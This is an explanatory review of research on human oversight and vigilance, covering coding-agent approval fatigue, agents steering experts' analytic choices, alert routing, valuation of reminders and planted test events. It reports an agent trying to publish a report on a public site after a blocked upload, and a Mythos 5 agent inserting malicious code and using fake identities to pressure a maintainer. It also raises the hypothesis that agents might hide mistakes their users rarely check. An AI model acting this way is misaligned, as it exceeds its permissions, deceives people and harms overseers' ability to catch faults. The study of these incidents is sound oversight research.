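A user who carefully reviews an agent's plan can still miss actions that the plan doesn't mention. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines how developers oversee coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe a shortcut among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt. A plan written before the upload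 failed would probably not have mentioned the public site, so even a user who read all of it would have had no warning.

### When the reviewer adopts the agent's opinion

Many of the decisions people make with an agent have no single right answer, unlike the question of whether a command will destroy a database. In those cases, an overseer can lose her independence without missing anything. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) explains that people usually assume an expert working with an agent still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial.

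Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme raised farms' productivity, then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. This involved four decisions, such as which measure of productivity to use, that each had two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. Its hidden instructions were to argue honestly for that answer, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

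Participants chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

This differs from missing a warning light because the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately and neither option was wrong, so there is no hit rate to calculate. But their accounts mostly left out where the choices had come from. An analyst in this position could check every line of her report, find no mistake, and still not realise how differently she would have done the analysis if the coin had landed the other way.

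The 15% figure probably exaggerates how unaware people were, because people justifying a statistical method normally explain its merits, not who suggested it. More direct evidence of unawareness is that 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This belief may have been partly right. The agent also had a randomly assigned leaning on the recommendation itself, but its effect of 17 percentage points was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Participants may have felt independent at the last step because most of the influence came before it.

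Expertise does not reliably make people better at noticing when they have been influenced. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter describes an experiment in which experienced estate agents relied on a manipulated listing price as heavily as students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it.

Recognising an AI's influence may not be enough to resist it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), some participants received advice from an AI that tailored its argument to their personal circumstances. They reported feeling more influenced than the others, yet they moved their rankings closer to the AI's.

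The analysts' trial has limits. The agent had instructions to take sides, and the participants were new to farming as a subject. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis, and that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. But agents are not neutral even without instructions to take sides. When the researchers ran one without them, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams used that agent, their analyses might agree and look like independent confirmation.

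The agent also seems to have made the work much better. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 6% of the analyses done with the agent had severe flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation might reasonably accept the agent's influence for these gains, but it would be wrong to treat the analyst's approval as an independent judgement of the agent's choices.

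### Whether agents make their overseers worse

Mitchell and colleagues think that people get worse at overseeing agents the more they do it, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to do her own work and also check the agent's. The agent produces reasoning, plans and actions faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. Since she does less of the work herself, she also loses the skill she needs to recognise mistakes, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. Someone who learns the job with an agent from the start may never acquire that skill.

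AI agents add a feedback loop that the industrial plants Bainbridge described did not have. Companies commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. Suppose tired users approve plans that are short and confident, and the company counts each approval as a success. Training will then favour such plans without anyone intending it, which makes approving without thinking even easier. An agent that could predict which failures its users rarely check for might also choose actions that hide its mistakes.

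The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue. The evidence of lost skill comes partly from developers' descriptions of their own experience and from other uses of AI. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that task is very different from deciding whether to approve a dangerous command. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as potential. Their phrase also combines two causes, though a person can lose a skill through lack of practice whether or not she oversees anything. If lack of practice is the main cause, regular work without the agent, which they recommend, should help.

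One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that they must authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. This explains why approving an agent's actions is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. The testers' 17% detection rate early in a session suggests that many professionals haven't learned yet.

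Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by removing most of the prompts. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They recommend setting out in advance what an agent may do without approval, and using automated checks where no judgement is needed. But they also want people to think more about the remaining decisions, for instance by recording their own view before they see the agent's, or by reviewing related changes together.

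Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. If Mitchell and colleagues are right about skill loss, someone who has left everything else to the agent will be badly prepared for those reviews.

### Choosing when to ask

A person may also judge the same request well at one moment and badly at another. Systems that ration human review usually select the riskiest cases. Conklin and colleagues object that this assumes the reviewer always has the same capacity. They propose routing cases by the reviewer's load as well as by risk. Their example is a sailor who monitors a submarine's computer network alongside other duties.

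Their system would estimate the sailor's load from data that the submarine already records, without attaching sensors to anyone. It would rate load as high if there were more than 15 nearby vessels to track, three manoeuvres in the past hour, or a torpedo in the water. It would separately estimate the risk of a cyberattack, which rises when the submarine communicates with the outside. When the submarine is evading a torpedo with its communications off, load is high and the risk of attack is low, so the system would hold back minor alerts. During a routine communications window, load is low and the risk is high, so the system would show the sailor more.

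The system could handle each alert automatically and keep a record, prompt the sailor to check only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, request a full review, or, if the submarine can communicate, pass the case to specialists on shore.

Nobody has tested the system, and Conklin and colleagues call its central claim, that such data predict how well people review, a hypothesis. They also warn that if the AI handles more cases when the sailor is busy, she may get used to accepting its decisions. They would keep a record of everything the system hid from her and periodically make her review some cases regardless.

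A coding agent already has a count of the prompts the user has answered in the session, which might serve the same purpose. In Anthropic's experiment, detection of dangerous commands fell from about 17% to about 5% as that count rose. But the same result suggests that this kind of routing could achieve little alone, because testers like these would have approved about 83% of dangerous commands even if every one had reached someone early in a session.

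### The reviewer who caught the code change

People can do much better in other circumstances. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing agents with access to the open internet on a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created fake identities online to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the change.

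Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, was the first to warn the maintainer that the code contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent argued with him, and a second account that it also controlled vouched for the change. Demir did not know that he was dealing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Claude to help evaluate it, which confirmed that he had been right.

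Demir had several advantages over a developer clicking through prompts. He was examining one change from a stranger rather than the latest of many requests from a tool he used every day. He had time to investigate, the competence to understand the code and a safe way to test it, and the maintainer had the authority to refuse it. His confidence fell even though his first judgement was correct, so it was a poor guide. Running the code gave him evidence that did not depend on his confidence.

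This one success is weak evidence of how often reviewers catch malicious code, and people are more likely to hear about attacks that somebody notices. However, AISI reviewed all 122 runs of its tests and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. It found no evidence of real-world harm, so it is fairly unlikely that another attack in those runs succeeded unnoticed.

AISI nevertheless judged that the margin was narrow in several cases, because it depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. AISI's staff were not watching the agents live. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and they discovered it on 28 July, after security monitoring flagged data leaving one of their systems through an anonymity network.

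## Reminders and other attention aids: whether people value them correctly

An attention aid is any tool that lowers the attention a task needs, such as a reminder, an alert or a simpler display. Operators who overrate their attention will probably undervalue these aids, because they think they would do nearly as well without them. Counting how many people use aids is a poor test of this, because someone who turns down a reminder may wrongly believe that she will remember, or may dislike being nagged.

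### Telling ignorance from dislike

In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) devised a test that separates the two by measuring how much more people would pay for an aid when the reward for the task went up.

Suppose a woman earns r dollars if she completes a task. Her chance of completing it is q₀ without a reminder and q₁ with one. Reminders also annoy her, which is as bad for her as losing n dollars. The most she should pay for the reminder is

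W = r(q₁ − q₀) − n

If the reward rises by $1, W rises by q₁ − q₀, the amount the reminder adds to her chance of success. The annoyance is the same at both rewards, so it doesn't affect the change in W.

For example, suppose the reminder raises her chance from 50% to 80% and annoys her as much as losing $1.50 would. With a reward of $3, the reminder adds 90 cents to her expected earnings, so W is −$0.60, meaning she should pay up to 60 cents to avoid it. With a reward of $4, W is −$0.30. She doesn't want the reminder in either case, but the larger reward raises its value to her by 30 cents, the same as it would for someone who loves reminders. If an aid saves effort, n can be negative, and the same reasoning holds.

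People may also try harder when the reward is larger, which changes both probabilities. This hardly matters for a small increase in the reward. If someone has already chosen their effort well, the benefit of a little more effort is about equal to the burden, so adjusting it leaves them almost no better off. For a large increase, one has to add up the reminder's benefit at every reward in between. Bronchetti and colleagues mostly compared rewards a dollar apart, and in the two experiments where they asked people for prices, the extra dollar barely affected how often people succeeded.

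The test shows whether people act as if they knew what an aid does for them, but not what they believe. Many shoppers know the sales tax rate and still ignore it when deciding what to buy. Similarly, someone could understand that reminders work but not take this into account when naming a price.

### Plans, reminders and sums

In the first experiment, 1,373 students and recent graduates took a free eight-week coding course. A planning tool could put three 15-minute study sessions in their calendars each week. Some people earned $1 or $2 a week for using the tool, others earned $2 or $5 for completing the three sessions, and a control group earned nothing.

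The researchers did not ask for prices in this experiment, so they tested a related prediction. If people value the tool correctly, paying them $1 to plan should raise the completion rate by as much as paying them $1 to complete the sessions raises the planning rate. In the first week, paying $1 for planning raised the planning rate by 18 percentage points, and making a plan raised a person's chance of completing the sessions by about 21 percentage points. Completion therefore rose by 21% of 18 points, or 3.8 points. Paying $1 for completion makes a plan worth about 21 cents more, so it should raise the planning rate by about 21% as much as paying $1 for planning does, which is also 3.8 points.

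The actual increase in planning was 2.5 points. People may therefore have undervalued the tool, but the gap was smaller than its standard error and disappeared over the full eight weeks. Bronchetti and colleagues estimate that people responded 74% as strongly as correct valuation predicts, but their data are also compatible with 100%.

The second experiment gave much clearer results. Researchers offered 2,306 online workers a bonus for completing a 20-minute survey that would open two days to six weeks later and stay open for one week. Before learning their delay and bonus, the workers chose between three reminder emails and various sums of money for each combination of four delays and four bonuses ($3, $4, $11 and $12). The researchers then sent reminders to a random 45% of the workers and withheld them from another 45%, whatever they had chosen. This let them measure the effect of the reminders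 separately from any difference between people who wanted them and people who didn't.

Reminders raised completion by 29 percentage points at the low bonuses and by 16 points at the high ones. Each extra dollar of bonus should therefore have made people willing to pay about 29 cents more for reminders at the low bonuses and 16 cents more at the high ones. They were willing to pay only 7 cents and 2 cents more, respectively. The 2-cent estimate is imprecise, but 16 cents is well outside its margin of error.

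The reminders' effect ranged from −7 to 40 points across the combinations of delay and bonus. Bronchetti and colleagues used this variation to estimate that when reminders were more effective, people's valuations of them rose only 16% as much as they should have. Reminders made more difference when the delay was long, because fewer people then completed the survey without them, yet people offered slightly less for reminders in that case.

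The workers' valuations implied that they expected reminders to have roughly no effect. They had no way of knowing how well these particular emails would work, but a sensible guess would be that they work about as well as reminders usually do, so expecting no effect would be sensible only if reminders usually do nothing. Someone who guessed this way would undervalue unusually effective reminders and overvalue unusually weak ones, without being biased overall. Underestimating how busy they would be doesn't explain the workers' valuations either, because someone who expects to have plenty of time for the survey should expect to act on a reminder, and so value it more.

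The third experiment involved no delay. Its 1,465 participants looked at an image of 100 sums, such as "10 + 12 = 23", and judged whether most were correct or incorrect. The split was always 60 to 40, and people got about 71% of these images right. One group could pay for an image with only ten sums, which raised accuracy by 19 percentage points. The other could pay for a clearer split of 95 to 5, which raised it by 26 points. The reward for a right answer was $2, $3 or $4, and everyone completed two rounds of seven images.

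| Aid | Rise in price per extra $1, if valued correctly | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders, low bonus | $0.29 | $0.07 |
| Reminders, high bonus | $0.16 | $0.02 |
| Ten sums, first round | $0.19 | $0.10 |
| Ten sums, second round | $0.19 | $0.03 |
| Clearer split, first round | $0.26 | −$0.01 |
| Clearer split, second round | $0.26 | $0.03 |

Feedback did not correct the error. Between rounds, the researchers told some participants how often they had been right on the hard and easy images, and what that was worth at each reward. This had no effect on the group with the clearer split, and it made the group with ten sums respond even less to the reward. The drop was largest among people who had done no better on the short images than on the long ones.

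These people may have been unlucky. Everyone saw only three or four images of each kind in the first round. If each person had a 71% chance of getting a long image right and a 90% chance with a short one, nearly half would do no better on three short images than on three long ones. In the experiment, 298 of the 666 people in the group did no better. The feedback was accurate, but it covered too few images to reveal a 19-point benefit. The experiment is weak evidence that feedback can't teach people how much an aid helps, though it shows that a small amount of true feedback can mislead them. A monitor who hears about only a few of her catches and misses could draw the wrong conclusion in the same way.

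### Using reminders too often

Psychologists have found what looks like the opposite error in studies of cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to an external tool. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews a series of experiments in which people used reminders more than was optimal.

In these experiments, a participant drags numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order. Some circles first appear in a colour, which means she must drag them to a different edge when their turn comes, but the colour soon fades. She can memorise the instruction or immediately move the circle next to the correct edge as a reminder. She must use her memory on some trials and reminders on others, which shows how accurate she is with each. On the remaining trials, she chooses between using her memory, which earns 10 points for each coloured circle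 she gets right, and using reminders, which earns fewer.

If she gets 60% right from memory, she earns an average of 6 points per circle. If she gets 96% right with reminders, she would earn the same when reminders pay

10 × 0.60 / 0.96 = 6.25 points

She should use reminders when they earn more than this and her memory when they earn less. If she switches to reminders at 5.25 points, she is biased towards them by 1 point. Because the calculation uses each person's own accuracy, someone with a poor memory can use many reminders without counting as biased.

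Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, tested 600 people, who got 59% right from memory and 96% with reminders. Their average bias was about half a point, which does little harm. The woman in the example would choose wrongly only when the reward with reminders was 6 points, and would then earn 5.76 points per circle instead of 6, a loss of 4%.

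The most obvious explanation for the bias towards reminders is that people underrate their memory, and in these experiments they usually do. Engeler and Gilbert (2020) tried to correct this in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*. Half of their 116 participants predicted their score before each practice trial and afterwards learned how far off they had been. This trained group underrated its memory by less than 1 percentage point on average, compared with nearly 15 points in the untrained control group. But the trained group was still biased towards reminders, by 1.64 points compared with 1.16 in the control group.

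The control group's beliefs could explain its whole bias. Its members got about 50% right from memory and 96% with reminders, but thought they would get about 36% and 90%. Someone with those beliefs should switch to reminders at about 3.9 points instead of 5.2, a bias of 1.3 points. By the same calculation, the trained group should have had almost no bias, so something other than underconfidence must have led its members to choose reminders.

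People who underrate their memory tend to use more reminders than they should, but the correlation in Boldt and colleagues' study was only −0.2. Some of that may be an artefact, because researchers use the same accuracy score to calculate both underconfidence and overuse. If someone does unusually well by chance on the trials without reminders, she will appear both to have underrated her memory and to have needed fewer reminders than she chose. In a brain-imaging study of 34 people, *Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle*, Zheng, Bo and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of −0.38 when they measured confidence relative to accuracy. When they used confidence alone, the correlation was −0.18 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

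Experiments that changed people's confidence are better evidence that confidence affects how often they use reminders. In one that Gilbert and colleagues describe, easy practice and encouraging feedback made people more confident without improving their memory, and they then used fewer reminders. But the people who received both became overconfident and still used reminders too often.

### Effort, risk and compulsivity

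Some people may choose reminders because memorising is unpleasant. If so, they should use their memory more when money is at stake. Gilbert and colleagues report that paying people for their points reduced the bias towards reminders but did not eliminate it.

Others may want a predictable result. With reminders, a person consistently gets nearly every circle right, whereas their score from memory varies. People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but become more willing to gamble when trying to avoid a loss. Fröscher, Friedrich and colleagues (2022), in *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses*, therefore described the same kind of choice in two ways. Some of their 141 participants earned points for each circle they got right. Others lost points, and lost fewer if they remembered without help. The bias was 2.00 points with gains and 0.81 with losses.

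In a second experiment, 300 people made both kinds of choice and received money for their points. This time the choices differed only in wording, so an offer to earn 7 points per circle with reminders became an offer to start with 10 and lose 3. The bias towards reminders was 1.28 points with gains and 0.58 with losses. These people underrated their accuracy with reminders by 11 percentage points and their accuracy from memory by 7, so on average their beliefs about accuracy don't explain the bias. It seems more likely that they disliked the effort or the uncertainty of relying on memory.

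An employer might well share an operator's preference for predictable results. The researchers count it as a bias when an operator gives up a few points on average to avoid an occasional very bad score, but in a power plant that choice could be good judgement.

Boldt and colleagues found that people who scored high on questionnaires about compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts set fewer reminders, relative to what was optimal for them, than people with lower scores. The researchers had predicted that high scorers would set more, much as some people repeatedly check that a door is locked. High scorers were also more confident relative to their performance, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference in reminder use. The researchers suggest that perfectionism may explain some of the rest, because perfectionists may feel that they ought to manage without help. All the relationships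 were weak, and the participants came from the general population, so the study provides little evidence about people with a diagnosis such as obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Age also seems to affect how people use reminders. In one study that Gilbert and colleagues review, older adults were overconfident about their memory and used too few reminders to make up for doing worse than younger people. In another, older adults were neither underconfident nor biased towards reminders. The usual finding that people overuse reminders therefore describes younger adults in a particular task, and a company with an older workforce should be careful about relying on it.

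### Why the two sets of findings disagree

The two methods define mistakes differently. In the circle task, someone who gives up points to avoid memorising is overusing reminders. In Bronchetti and colleagues' price test, avoiding effort is a good reason to want an aid, and the calculation removes the effects of both effort and annoyance. A person who knew exactly how good her memory was, but hated using it, could be biased according to the circle task and still value reminders correctly according to the price test.

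The same person can also overvalue an aid when the stakes are low and undervalue it when they are high. Suppose an aid adds 25 percentage points to her chance of success. Ignoring any effort it saves, the aid is worth 25 cents when the reward is $1 and $1 when the reward is $4. If she is willing to pay 50 cents in both cases, she overvalues it in the first and undervalues it in the second.

In the experiment with sums, when the reward was $3, both groups were willing to pay about 50 cents on average in the first round, while the aids added 57 and 78 cents to their expected earnings. So people saw some value in the aids, but they didn't pay more when more was at stake. They may have misjudged how much the aids helped, or they may have named a price that seemed reasonable and not recalculated it when the reward changed by a dollar. If the second explanation is right, the experiment is better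 evidence of how people set prices than of how they see their own attention.

Engeler and Gilbert describe an experiment in which the bias towards reminders disappeared when researchers told people which of two options was likely to earn them more points. With that advice, people were apparently willing to give up their preferred strategy. It would be useful to know whether the same advice would make people pay the right amount for an aid, since putting a price on an email is harder than choosing between two offers of points.

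Delay probably explains some of the disagreement. In the circle task, people need to remember for only a few seconds, and they have just felt how hard it is to keep several instructions in mind. The online workers had to imagine forgetting a survey weeks later. Bronchetti and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people paid more for a rebate than it was worth to them, apparently because they overestimated their chances of remembering to claim it. Engeler and Gilbert cite a study in which young adults were overconfident about remembering tasks outside the laboratory. But delay cannot be the whole explanation, because people also undervalued the easier sums, which they worked on within minutes of naming a price.

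The difference between memory and attention can't explain this either. Reminder emails and moving a circle both help people remember, yet people undervalued the emails and overused the circles. It may matter more whether people can see what work an aid saves them. It is easy to see that ten sums are less work than a hundred, but harder to imagine how much a split of 95 to 5 helps. In the first round, people's prices for the ten sums rose by about half as much as they should have, while their prices for the clearer split did not rise at all. Bronchetti and colleagues suggest this is because shortening a task is a more familiar way to make it easier. If so, people may value a checklist that saves them from memorising 20 steps more than an alarm that catches faults they would miss without knowing it.

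Researchers could test these explanations by varying the money at stake in the circle task and asking people both to choose between offers and to name a price for reminders. If the same people overused reminders but barely raised their price when the stakes went up, the two sets of findings would be compatible.

### Sharing a tracking task with a computer

Following several moving objects at once resembles monitoring more than memorising where to drag a circle does. In *Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 19 identical circles, six of which lit up as targets. They chose how many of the six to track, watched all the circles move for 11 seconds, then had to click on the targets they had chosen. They gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each mistake. After 25 rounds alone, they did 50 rounds with a computer partner, which tracked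 the targets they had not chosen and added its points to theirs.

In the first experiment, 26 people chose to track an average of 3.4 targets when working alone and 2.7 with the computer. The researchers had not told them that the computer never made a mistake. In the second experiment, the researchers told another 26 people that it was perfect, and those people behaved similarly. Wahn and Schmitz (2024), in *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, summarize both experiments by saying that people tracked about three targets alone and two with the computer, so they handed over about one.

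People were more willing to use the computer than that description suggests. The computer also took the two or three targets they had left untracked when working alone. In the first experiment, it tracked an average of 3.3 of the six targets. People would still have scored the most by giving it all six, because they might make mistakes on any they kept.

They may have kept some because they overrated their tracking, wanted to avoid boredom, or felt they ought to do the job they were being paid for. Wahn and Schmitz tested the last two possibilities in three experiments with 78 students. Anyone who gave the computer all six targets could spend the round on a puzzle that involved rotating shapes in their head. People were more willing to hand over the tracking when they had this other task to do, whether or not it paid extra, and when they knew how reliable the computer was.

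Boredom and a sense of duty would both explain this result. Overconfidence explains it less well, because being offered a puzzle gives people no reason to think less of their ability to track circles. An operator who insists on watching a screen that a machine could watch better may therefore judge her own attention accurately and just want something to do.

Handing everything over to the computer was right in these experiments only because the computer was perfect. In the flight simulator experiments described earlier, people who were busy with other tasks also left the gauges to the automation, and then missed the faults it failed to catch. If a second task makes operators more willing to use an aid, it could also make them less likely to check it. An employer needs to know how often the aid fails before deciding whether adding the second task is an improvement.

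### What carries over to professional monitors

The participants in all these experiments were students, recent graduates, online workers or other volunteers. None had more than about $40 at stake, for completing every week of the coding course. Professional monitors have more practice and much more at stake, but they seldom hear about the faults they miss, so they may find it even harder to learn how much an aid helps them.

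The circle task probably applies least well to monitoring. Its participants knew what they had to remember and could feel when it was too much. A monitor is watching for something that may never happen, and her attention can drift without her noticing. People were confident that they would spot a vanishing scarf, which suggests that she may be less cautious about her attention than people are about their memory for coloured circles.

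The finding that people barely respond to higher stakes could matter more, particularly for the managers who usually decide whether to buy an aid. If an alarm raises the chance of catching a fault from 60% to 85%, it is worth $250 for each fault that would do $1,000 of damage, and $25,000 for each that would do $100,000. A manager who valued the first alarm correctly, but whose valuation then rose only 16% as fast as it should, would value the second at about $4,200. He would underinvest most where failures do the most harm. This is a big extrapolation from rewards of $3 and $12, and a company buying expensive equipment may calculate its value instead of relying on a manager's intuition.

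Operators can still ignore an aid or switch it off, and they may have good reasons, such as a fear that its false alarms will disrupt their work. In Bronchetti and colleagues' terms, false alarms are part of n, the nuisance of having the aid, so an operator who rejects an alarm has not necessarily overrated her attention. A company could learn more by measuring how many extra faults the alarm helps operators catch, then asking how much nuisance they would accept from it on equipment where a missed fault costs the company little and on equipment where it costs a lot. If they would accept about the same amount on both, they are probably undervaluing the alarm on the equipment where missed faults cost more.

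Habit could also keep operators from using a good aid. In an experiment by Scarampi and Gilbert, which Gilbert and colleagues describe, some people first had to rely on memory and others had to use reminders. When they were later free to choose, both groups tended to stick with what they had been doing. If a company trains its operators to watch without an alarm so that they learn the job properly, they may keep working that way after it installs one.

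## Feedback, test events and other ways to improve monitoring

An operator who prefers to monitor without an alarm might still accept help that improves her detection of faults or shows her how well she detects them. Help can do one without the other. Suppose she catches 60% of faults and thinks she catches 70%. If some form of help raised her detection rate to 75% and her estimate to 95%, she would catch more faults but overestimate her detection rate by 20 percentage points instead of 10. Most research on these kinds of help has measured only detection.

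### Regular scores

People may let their performance slip because they get no feedback on it. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested whether regular scores prevent this. Students watched characters flash for 40 milliseconds each, about one a second, and pressed a key when they saw a zero instead of a D or a backward D. One character in six was a zero. After every 90 characters, the task paused for ten seconds while some students saw a score and the rest saw only a countdown. The score was the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, so a student who caught 80% of the zeros and responded wrongly to 5% of the other characters saw "75%".

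The first experiment had 595 students and lasted nine minutes. Based on the researchers' fitted trend lines, the hit rate fell by about 13 percentage points among students who saw no scores and about 2 points among those who did. In the second experiment, which had 99 students and lasted 18 minutes, it fell by about 23 points without scores and 7 with them. Part of the benefit in the first experiment came from a jump in performance after students saw their first score. From then on, their sensitivity also declined, but less than that of students without scores.

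Robison and colleagues ran a third experiment to find out why scores help. If scores mainly motivate people, the benefit should disappear when the scores stop. If they work metacognitively, by helping people notice and correct their own lapses, some of the benefit should last. The researchers gave 281 students scores throughout an 18-minute task, for the first half only, or not at all. The scores made no difference, even while students were receiving them, so the experiment could not separate the two explanations. Students' ratings of their own motivation fell by similar amounts in all three groups.

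The students in the third experiment attended a much more selective university than those in the first two, and they did better on both the task and the reasoning tests. In a further analysis, feedback helped people with low reasoning scores the most and people with the highest scores hardly at all. Robison and colleagues suggest that the highest scorers may already keep track of their own performance well. This analysis was not planned, though, and the universities may have differed in other ways that mattered.

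Robison and colleagues review older experiments that provide evidence about the two explanations. Soldiers who had feedback while training to detect improvised explosive devices did better in a later test without feedback, so they had apparently learned something that lasted. But false feedback, which is unrelated to how well people are doing, has also improved performance. It can't teach people to recognise their lapses, so it must work in some other way, perhaps by making people think about how they are doing. In one experiment, asking people to rate their own performance reduced the decline about as much as real feedback did.

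An employer could try this cheaply by asking operators every half-hour what share of the faults they think they have caught. The result with false feedback is also a warning that flattering scores might improve operators' detection while making them overconfident. Robison and colleagues did not ask students to estimate their hit rates, so it is unclear whether the real scores improved the students' self-knowledge.

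### Planting events with known answers

To score a monitor accurately, an employer must know when the real faults occurred, including those she missed. One solution is to plant some faults, because the employer can then check which of them she missed. Many airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The system then notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. Planted threats also make targets more common, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect.

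In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the method on students searching for rare letters. In their last experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Planting 50 extra targets among 150 ordinary displays raised the share of targets students found in the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%. In another experiment, with 32 students, larger displays and eye tracking, the share rose similarly, from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms stayed rare in both experiments.

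Many other remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which researchers showed people which parts of the display they had not looked at, made them wait before answering, or split the display into two halves shown in turn. None of these methods reduced the effect of rarity.

However, planted targets help people find only targets of the same kind. In one experiment, where all the planted targets were of one kind, such as Ts, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Adding the planted Ts had reduced the share of displays containing an O from 10% to 7.5%. Eye tracking showed that the benefit was specific because students looked first at shapes resembling the target that the researchers had planted most often, and did not search more of the display. An operator who often sees planted sensor failures will probably get better at spotting sensor failures,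 but may get no better at spotting a leaking valve or a failure that nobody thought to plant.

In the last experiment, half the students were not told whether they had hit or missed the planted targets, yet the targets helped them about as much as they helped the students who were told. Students with feedback did better overall, but their advantage was not reliably larger with planted targets than without them, so it may have been a chance difference between the groups. The planted targets seem to help mainly by making people expect more targets.

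Evidence from airports is harder to get because data on screeners' performance are often secret. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that had adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not. The airports that adopted it may also have differed in other ways, such as having better training. Screeners said the system made their work more engaging.

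### Learning to spot the tests

Screeners may learn to recognise planted threats by their artificial look. Their scores would then overstate how many real threats they catch, and they might start searching for flaws in the image instead of weapons. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate the realism of 600 images with planted threats. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle. Others were in places a terrorist would be unlikely to choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

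These ratings may overstate how often screeners recognise a test during their normal work, because the researchers had shown them examples of each flaw and told them to look for it. When asked more generally whether the threat looked artificial, the screeners said yes for only 14% of the images.

Screeners at this airport caught 88% of planted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this overstates how many real threats they would catch, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. But unrealistic images could have raised the rate by at most about 6 percentage points. Even if the screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall.

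By contrast, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites an undercover operation in which baggage screeners missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives. The two figures come from different tests, but unrealistic images alone could not explain such a large difference. The people carrying the mock weapons may have hidden them better, or used kinds the screeners had not seen before.

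A screener also needs many tests to learn her hit rate precisely. If she catches 44 of 50 planted threats, her score is 88%, but her long-run rate could easily be anywhere from 76% to 94%. Precision matters under EU rules because airport screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

Better placement of the threats would make the tests more realistic. Screeners found a problem with 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the threats in bags. They would still put some in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop checking trays carefully.

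Of the supports described here, planted events give people the most direct information about what they miss. But researchers have not established whether screeners who receive their scores get better at estimating how many real threats they catch. A company could also use planted events to measure how much another aid helps, which would be a better guide to the aid's value than people's willingness to pay for it.

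### Breaks and shorter watches

Mackworth's observers recovered completely after a half-hour break, and laboratory results like his have influenced rules about breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite rules that require a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening. Their study casts doubt on whether experts need such frequent breaks.

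Researchers examined how the reading of mammograms changed as 360 specialists in England worked through up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. For most specialists, this took over two hours. The data covered 1,069,566 women. The specialists did not detect significantly fewer cancers as they went on. They also became faster and called fewer women back for further tests. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th woman. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that difference would amount to 28,400 recalls.

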